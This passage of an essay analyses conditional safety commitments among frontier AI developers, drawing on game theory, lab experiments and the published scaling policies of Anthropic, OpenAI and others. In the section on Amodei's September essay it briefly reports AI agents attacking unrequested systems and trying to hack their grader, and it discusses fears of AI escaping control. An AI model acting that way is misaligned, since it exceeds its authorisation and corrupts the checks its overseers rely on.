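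Some of the gain from speed is business taken from rivals, but a better model also brings in money that no rival would have earned, from customers who had no use for the old one. A matched delay costs a developer that money whatever its rivals do, so the larger this part of the gain is, the sooner each developer will want to resume. AI delays also differ from tariff deals in who is at risk. Tariffs mainly hurt foreign exporters, whose government takes part in the negotiations, while an unsafe AI model could hurt anyone. A deal that satisfies every developer may therefore still allow a faster pace than the public would choose.

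### Offers that bind

Repeated play and trade theory both rely on the consequences of a breach. Other economists have tried to make a breach impossible or pointless by having each side bind itself to a conditional offer before anyone acts.

Joel Guttman proposed in 1978 that players begin by announcing how much they will add to one another's contributions. Suppose every dollar that developer A or B spends on shared safety research is worth 60 cents to each of them. Neither spends anything alone. But if B has bound itself to add 67 cents to every dollar from A, A's dollar buys $1.67 of research, which is worth $1 to A. At any higher rate, A gains by spending. B also gains, because it pays 67 cents for research that is worth $1 to it. Guttman argued that selfish players would choose such matching rates on their own.

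In Hal Varian's 1994 scheme, each developer in the two-developer table binds itself to pay the other slightly more than 2 for holding back. If both hold back, the payments cancel and each keeps its 3. If A races alone, it gets 5 but owes B the payment, which leaves it just under 3. If B races, A gets about 2 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by holding back whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Neither gains by dropping its offer, because the other would then race.

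*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* lists everyday devices of this type. In a legal contract, each party commits to perform if the other does. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price removes the competitor's reason to undercut it, and customers end up paying the monopoly price. A pact among AI companies could hurt customers in the same way.

### When both sides wait

If two developers each promise "I will if you will", both can end up waiting, because they keep their promises whether both stop or neither does. They may not even know that they are both willing. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) notes that preferences are private, so two people who would each cooperate with a cooperator may both act defensively.

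A deadline removes the need for anyone to go first. Suppose A and B each promise, "If both of us have signed by February 1, both of us stop on March 1." Signing commits A to nothing unless B also signs. With more parties, a clearing house can work out who must stop. Suppose A will stop if at least one other company does, B and C will each stop if at least two others do, and D will stop only if four others do. The largest group whose conditions all hold is A, B and C, so the clearing house binds those three and leaves D free. Economists call such schemes conditional contribution mechanisms. Even with a deadline, each company could still cheat on March 1, so the promise must be binding or the companies must expect to deal with each other again.

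The parties also have to agree on how much to give up, which climate negotiators struggled to do. Before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they considered at least ten formulas for national emission limits and agreed on none, according to MacKay and colleagues. Countries then named their own figures, which ranged from an 8% cut to a 10% increase. MacKay and colleagues proposed instead a single minimum carbon price that would bind every country that joined. Each country could reach it through taxes or tradable permits and would keep the revenue. As in their $10 game, where the lowest pledge binds everyone, a country could safely propose a high price because it would never have to do more than the others. They compared this to drivers accepting a common speed limit lower than almost any of them would choose alone, and noted that enforcing limits drivers had picked for themselves would achieve nothing.

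Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, call a uniform price a natural focal point, meaning an answer that people can converge on because it stands out. For AI developers, the focal point might be a waiting period of equal length for every company, during which none could use a new model to improve later ones. The lowest-pledge rule has an obvious flaw, since one company that pledges zero weeks sets the wait at zero for everyone.

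### Rules that depend on the other side's rule

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz took conditional offers to their logical conclusion with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other player's program and then moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

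The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to papers from the 1980s. If A and B both submit it, both programs hold back and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even though they play only once. But the program is brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

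A more tolerant program checks what the other will do, for example by simulating it. But if developer A's program simulates B's, and B's simulates A's, neither ever finishes. Two developers who wait for each other have the same problem. The remedy in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) is to have each program cooperate without simulating with some small probability, and simulate otherwise. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations stops after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, so the program simulating it cooperates too, and so does each program above that. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares this to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other player.

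The other way is to look for a proof. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a program that defects unless it can prove, in a limited number of steps, that its opponent will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, the program cooperates with a copy of itself, even though this seems circular because each copy must first prove that the other will cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. The program meets this condition because it is designed to cooperate when it finds the proof.

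These results give "I will if you will" a precise meaning and show that its circularity is harmless if it is drafted well. They also show that the default matters. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) treats a program that never finishes as having made a preset move, such as defecting. Similarly, two developers waiting for each other will keep training, because that is what they were already doing, unless an escape clause makes restraint the default.

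Duclaux and colleagues suggest that company bylaws or government constitutions could serve as the program. A developer's published safety policy partly fits, since rivals can read it. But the mathematics also requires the rule to be fixed, as a submitted program is, and a company can rewrite its policy after reading its rival's.

### How people behave in the laboratory

All these schemes assume selfish players who calculate well. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured how many people match others without any threat or contract. The experimenters put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so a student always earned more by keeping it. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other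 three. The students played once, and each had a one in four chance that their table would decide their payment.

Half of the students gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever others did, and another 14% matched others up to about half of the tokens and then gave less. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern. Economists still disagree about how much of this matching comes from confusion. In some experiments, people matched computer players about as often as human ones, although a computer gains nothing from generosity. In another, most of the strong matchers matched only when doing so made everyone better off, which suggests that they understood the game.

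However, few people match in full. Only four of the 44 students matched exactly, and 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. If everyone gives 90% of what the group gave last time, contributions halve in about seven rounds, even without free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, conclude that this imperfect matching drives the decline of cooperation in such games. Cooperation could erode in the same way under a reciprocity clause that lets each developer judge what counts as a match.

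Negotiating one common commitment seems to help groups cooperate. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, had 500 people bargain in groups of four over how much to invest in a shared project. In the main experiments, group members had different amounts of money and stood to gain different amounts. Some groups negotiated individual pledges. Others negotiated a package with a tailored amount for each member, which everyone had to accept. The rest negotiated one minimum for all, which was set by the lowest proposal and bound everyone who took part. The table shows how much they invested as a share of the amount that was best for the group.

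| What the group negotiated | Deal enforced | Deal not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 45% | 34% |
| A tailored package | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 83% | 52% |

The tailored packages failed mostly because only 43% of the negotiations over them ended in agreement. The packages people did agree on were ambitious. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four members identical, tailored packages did as well as the common minimum, since equal shares were then the obvious answer. Frontier developers are far from identical, so they would probably do better to negotiate one common minimum than a separate commitment for each company.

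The right-hand column bears most directly on whether matched concessions enforce themselves. Selfish players should have invested nothing there, since they could break the agreement without penalty and a new group formed after every round. With a common minimum, players still invested about half of the best amount. Enforcement added 31 points to that, more than it added to either of the other designs, so a good clause seems to make enforcement more valuable.

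### A danger that nobody can locate

A shared danger can sometimes deter cheating. Barrett argues that climate treaties can sustain full cooperation if everyone knows exactly where disaster begins, because a party that cheats would then suffer the disaster too. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 people in groups of ten. Each person could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Members first announced non-binding pledges and then bought their chips in a single round.

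Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. Ten of those 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten avoided it. In the other 20 groups, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200. Those groups bought about 79 chips on average, and the loss was certain in 16 of them and at least 80% likely in the rest. Their members had pledged slightly more than people who knew the threshold, but around four in five then bought less than they had pledged.

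The collapse occurred because the uncertain threshold made a chip worth less to its buyer than the €1 it cost. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 1% of €15, or €0.15, to each member, and every chip also pays each member €0.05. The chip is therefore worth €2 to the ten members together, but its buyer loses €0.80. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has already bought 149 chips, the last chip saves its buyer €15.

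If the range is *w* chips wide, another chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covers the €1 cost only if *w* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges narrower and wider than this, each with ten groups of ten students. Four of the ten groups were completely safe when the range was 145 to 155, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escape, but every group failed when the range was 140 to 160.

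Later experiments are less stark. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell gave groups a warning halfway through a ten-round game. A warning that narrowed the threshold to within 10% raised contributions, but one that narrowed it to within 30% did not. Their newer experiment with 750 people, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, found that uncertainty did not reduce contributions when reaching the expected threshold took half of the players' money. When it took three quarters, 64% of groups reached the threshold under certainty and 28% under uncertainty. So uncertainty does the most harm where restraint requires a large sacrifice.

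AI developers know much less about the danger they face than these players did. Several have set safety thresholds, levels of capability at which stated safeguards are supposed to be in place, but nobody can say, even to within a factor of two, at what level a model would escape human control. A developer that held back from one more step up in capability would therefore bear the whole loss itself, in return for a small reduction in a risk that everyone shares. Developers can face this tradeoff even if they all believe the danger is real.

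In theory, cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, even the range from 100 to 200 would have supported cooperation. A developer who thinks AI could kill everyone may well hold back under great uncertainty. But cooperation requires every developer to fear the loss that much, and their estimates differ.

The more practical course is to replace the unknown threshold with one that the parties choose, such as a limit on the computing power used in a single training run. Everyone would know where the limit was, but crossing it would not by itself cause a disaster, so the other parties would have to impose the penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this approach for the climate, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that did not join. Among AI developers,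 the penalty would most likely be that the others withdraw from the agreement, a threat that deters a company only if it expects its rivals to notice a violation.

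## The AI developers' case for conditional restraint

Frontier developers have mostly written their conditions for restraint alone. Each company publishes a safety policy that states what it will do if rivals are careful or careless, and each judges its rivals' conduct for itself. Anthropic's policy best shows how these clauses have changed. In 2023 rivals' conduct mattered only in an extreme emergency, but since early 2026 it has determined whether Anthropic promises its strongest safeguards at all.

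### From emergency exception to escape clause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company described levels of model capability and the safeguards each would require, and promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

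At first, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Even then, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only if AI would help to stop the catastrophe. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

Version 2, from October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the full wording. The clause applies if another developer without equivalent safeguards passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic then "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest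 significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

This escape clause has a concession, a condition and a response, but no test for whether the condition has been met. Nobody outside Anthropic checks what the rival has done, and the clause sets no standard of evidence. It also sets no minimum that Anthropic must always meet.

Anthropic's reason for the clause was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". That is plausible for misuse. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second unguarded model gives them little more. It is much less plausible for accidents, because every poorly controlled model is another chance for something to go wrong. If each model independently carried a 5% risk of disaster, three would carry a combined risk of about 14%, and a fourth would add more than four points, almost as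 much as the first.

### Why Anthropic would not promise to pause alone

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3. One reason, according to Anthropic (2026), was that it had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed the policy's thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not establish that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory trials ended, more powerful models were available. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety rules.

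The other problem was that one company might be unable to put higher levels of safeguards in place by itself. Anthropic had done so with its third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But the research institute RAND had judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

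Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In this example, there is an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic rushes and builds very powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if anyone else builds it first. If Anthropic and its rivals are equally likely to be first, racing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. If Anthropic stops alone, the chance falls to 60%.

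Suppose the chance of a good outcome would be 90% if everyone slowed down. For a developer that cares only about a good outcome, mutual restraint is worth 90, racing while the others hold back is worth 80, a general race 70, and holding back alone 60. This is a stag hunt, and the developer should hold back if it thinks the others are more likely than not to do the same. A rival that considers itself the careful one can use the same numbers with the names swapped. Both should want the same deal, even though they cannot both be right about who is more careful. A developer that also values the profits from winning may prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, in which case it faces a prisoner's dilemma again.

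The 60% figure is the weakest number here. It depends on the assumption that the other developers would remain as careless as before if Anthropic paused alone, which critics dispute. If the pause made them careful enough to raise their chance above 70%, Anthropic would do better to pause.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a company in the race can improve its rivals' behaviour, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This works best for the leading company, though Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

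The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account, but the spread of safety policies after 2023 fits it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of Anthropic's. Such pressure should work best for practices that attract staff or customers. A late model probably attracts fewer of either, so a developer would want a promise in return for a delay.

Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he believes that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was not possible.

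### What Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do

Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 2.2 required that a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress have, at minimum, security that would stop state-level adversaries from stealing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Version 3 recommends that level of security to all frontier developers, but Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the recommendation unilaterally. Its unilateral promises for such a model are to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, assess its models' alignment and publish regular Risk Reports. It also promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections.

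A deal could make some of the recommended safeguards cheaper. Anthropic would base security requirements on the strongest likely thieves that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights, so each new member could slightly reduce what the others need to spend on security. One tariff cut, by contrast, does not make the next one cheaper.

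Anthropic may still use a version of the reasoning behind the old escape clause, justifying a decision to go ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. If it does so when industry-wide risk is high, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with those companies' safeguards and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report.

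### What triggers Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, contains three promises about rivals in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Two of the promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models cross it if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if effective computing power ordinarily grew 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold. A forecast of this doubling is enough, because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" it.

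The first promise applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second applies when there is "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then at least match those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay its work until it can do so.

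The third applies at any level of capability. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay anything to do so.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and its nearest rival is a year behind. Anthropic must delay until its safety argument is strong enough. If two rivals then catch up and both have strong safety arguments, Anthropic must match their safeguards. But if only one of them has a strong argument, Anthropic doesn't have to delay or match safeguards. One careless company releases Anthropic from its duty to the rest, as with the chief executives' pledge that protesters demanded in San Francisco.

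This gap is deliberate, because it is the situation in which Anthropic thinks pausing alone would do harm. It may also be the most common situation. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long, clear lead would be unusual, and the second promise applies only if every close competitor is safe. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, and in the current appendix it says it "would strongly consider" one.

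### The reversed default

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's stronger commitments were always conditional in principle, because an escape clause let the company lower its initially high safeguards if competitors lagged. Under Version 3, Anthropic instead starts from lower safeguards and promises to raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

This turned an escape clause into something close to "I will if you will". When Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, it now keeps the lower safeguards in place instead of the higher ones, because it needs clear or strong evidence before the delay promises apply. Anthropic writes in the appendix that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. The change therefore made it more likely that all developers will wait for one another.

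Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy, then came to prefer it. They reason that if Anthropic could not meet its own standard, it could pause and fall behind, invoke the escape clause and be tempted to understate the risk it added, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A company has less reason to hide a high risk if it can report the risk without having to stop.

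They also see a loss, because a real pause would have shown governments and other companies that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report admitting to high risk cannot show this in the same way while the company carries on. Some of the many companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

### Clauses at other companies

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The developer that is behind would end the race by giving way, without asking for anything in return. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project shared its values, and companies rarely judge their competitors generously.

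In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protections. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's escape clause did not include this last requirement. Two companies that both follow OpenAI's rule cannot keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because neither may let its safeguards fall below the other's. A third company with no safeguards could still lead both to weaken theirs substantially.

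Google DeepMind had taken a position close to Anthropic's a year earlier. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That month, Meta set the threshold for its most serious risk category at models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that people could already create with other tools might not count.

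The table compares the clauses that set out a response to rivals' conduct.

| Clause | Trigger | Response | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful project with shared values nears AGI first | Stop competing and help it | Leaves the race |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor | May loosen its restrictions | Down |
| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival nears or passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, posing a serious risk | May lower safeguards, must admit the risk and seek regulation | Down |
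| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers adopt similar safeguards | May adopt the recommended safeguards | Up |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower safeguards, but must keep them above the rival's | Down, to a floor |
| Anthropic, Appendix A | Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model | Must delay until it has a strong safety case | Up, while the lead lasts |
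| Anthropic, Appendix A | All close rivals have strong safety cases | Must match their safeguards, with delay if necessary | Up |
| Anthropic, Appendix A | A rival has a better safeguard at similar cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | Up, without a promised delay |

In every row, the company that made the promise also judges whether the trigger has occurred. That makes these clauses weaker than the tariff agreements of the 1930s, in which each government could see what the other charged and withdraw its own cuts in response. It also means a rival cannot invoke any of them, so Google DeepMind would have no agreement to enforce if it improved its safeguards and Anthropic failed to match them.

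### The three steps of September 2026

On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed a broader kind of coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that two things had changed his mind about the pace of AI. First, progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar, more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

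He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

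Anthropic committed immediately and unilaterally to the first step, which would let others check its conduct. It asked governments to require the same of other companies, but did not reserve a right to withdraw if they refused. Amodei left the more demanding second step, slowing progress, to a joint agreement. He thought it needed the whole industry, along with government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. This order is sensible because a company has little reason to rely on a joint promise to slow down if it cannot check whether the others have slowed.

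The second step also has a limit similar to that of the first promise in Appendix A. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slowed more than that, he argued, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. In both cases, a developer can use its lead to work on safety, but its duty to hold back ends when the lead is gone.

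According to Berkowitz, three rivals replied the same day. About an hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the details needed work but the direction was correct.

Only Altman offered a specific concession. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Anthropic's evaluators were to get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, so OpenAI had a concrete model to copy. Altman also accepted that putting safety first would involve tradeoffs, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

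OpenAI made its promise within a day, without a contract or a threat. This suggests that going first can work, at least when the concession is fairly easy to make and popular with the public. It is weaker evidence that going first would work for delays. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared both companies that night to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show they really wanted regulation that favoured them.

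Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how.

### The 14-day wait and the six-week delay

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, asked for a law that would bind every frontier company. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the proposal's five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing of the frontier. According to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the government could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and also from training it or using it internally.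 This would give developers an outside enforcer, which they now lack. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a company that blames its weaker promises on a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and the essay partly does so.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor, the successor builds another, and no human takes part in or understands the process.

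Anthropic said it would try a shorter version without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. According to a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), even this pause prevents "the tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model starts work on the next one immediately. It also gives researchers two weeks to study the new model before it influences its successor.

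Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had. The delay was to last at least six weeks, and longer if necessary. He said that no security incident had caused it. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is almost half the lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between training runs, in which case the delay would set it back much less.

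Anthropic attached no reciprocity clause to these two steps, which are among its clearest towards slower development in 2026. Amodei describes them as voluntary and unilateral, and the 14-day wait as an experiment. This is consistent with Anthropic's case against pausing alone, which concerns halts long enough to let careless developers take the lead. It suggests that a developer can make small concessions by itself and needs others to match it mainly for large ones. Anthropic adopted the 14-day wait alone, but asked the government to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone.

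The public response was not encouraging. One user replied to Amodei's announcement that they hoped Google would crush the companies calling for restraint, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 used the remark as the headline of its article *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). A few angry comments are weak evidence of what customers will do, but conditional promises are supposed to prevent developers from losing customers to a faster rival.

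### OpenAI's counter-proposal

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes a statement in which Altman added that the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits together and put safeguards in place before each increase.

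OpenAI has also made concessions. Its November 30 statement mentions a pause in training earlier in the year, and Amodei's essay credits it with assessing the risks of internal training and use since the summer. The company shares its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and Reece thinks OpenAI clearly wants Anthropic to do the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity on November 22 as an industry-wide measure of capability. If other companies accepted it, it might serve as the test that a shared limit would need.

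Neither OpenAI's pause nor Anthropic's six-week delay was conditional on the other, though the two look like matched concessions. As of early December, the clearest case of one developer matching another's concession was still OpenAI's September promise on embedded evaluators.

The November proposals will be harder to match because they restrict different things. As Reece observes, Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how far it gets ahead of people. A company could therefore keep to one proposal while doing what the other is meant to prevent. It could race to OpenAI's capability limit without breaking it, or go far beyond that limit while stopping for 14 days after every new model.

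## The case against waiting for a match

Anthropic postponed its next training run in late 2026 without asking any rival to do the same, although its written policy makes its largest promises depend on what rivals do. Critics of such policies complain that a condition gives every company an excuse to carry on, and that bargaining spreads restraint slowly because rivals may copy a visible first step sooner than they would sign a joint agreement. People can hold either view without the other, and some of the harshest critics of conditional promises have no faith in voluntary examples either.

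### An excuse that is always available

Suppose a developer promises to match its close rivals' safeguards once all of them have strong ones. If there are four rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is about 41%. With eight rivals, it is about 17%. So the condition usually fails even if most companies behave well. The developer also decides whether the condition has failed, and it gains if it has.

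In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects rivals' conduct to become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead, however great the risk, whenever holding back would require a large sacrifice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had said that if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing, Anthropic would do as well or better. Mowshowitz replies that this only commits Anthropic to be as responsible as its least responsible major rival. A dangerous model is just as dangerous when a competitor's model is worse. He also expects other companies to become less willing to make sacrifices once the most safety-minded company has endorsed the reasoning behind racing.

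Companies also help create the conditions they cite. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy inside Anthropic, regretted that there was no strong political will to slow AI down. I.M.J. McInnis, a LessWrong commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that Amodei could have helped build that will, but had opened many of his essays by disparaging a pause.

A company can also easily rewrite its own policy. In an earlier exchange on LessWrong, someone complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force a pause, and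 by April 2026 it stood near 0%. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, has said that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 of the policy by January 2025, 13 months before Anthropic published that version.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospect of public anger was the only thing enforcing Anthropic's old policy. He now wants the company to say it "intends" to do things rather than that it has committed to them.

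In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that it is immoral for a company to make its restraint conditional on that of others. A company on track to destroy the world, he argues, should take any chance to delay that outcome. He supposes that AI will escape human control after six more generations of models, so that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay this by 84 days in all. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants a law to impose on everyone would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Most of the possible delay therefore depends on others. But the 84-day figure also assumes that everyone else waits when Anthropic does. If a rival one month behind keeps going, even a very long wait by Anthropic may delay the dangerous model by only a month. How much of a chance of delay a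 company gets by stopping alone is a factual question that Häggström's principle doesn't settle.

The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that governments require those supervisors. Karpf compares voluntary monitoring to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. He wants stronger enforcement by regulators, and an unconditional promise would not satisfy him, because a company can rewrite that too. Anthropic's 2023 policy was close to unconditional, and the company widened its exceptions after 13 months. Unlike the 41%, which is an objection to conditions, the ease of rewriting is an objection to any voluntary promise.

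### Whether an honest condition is better

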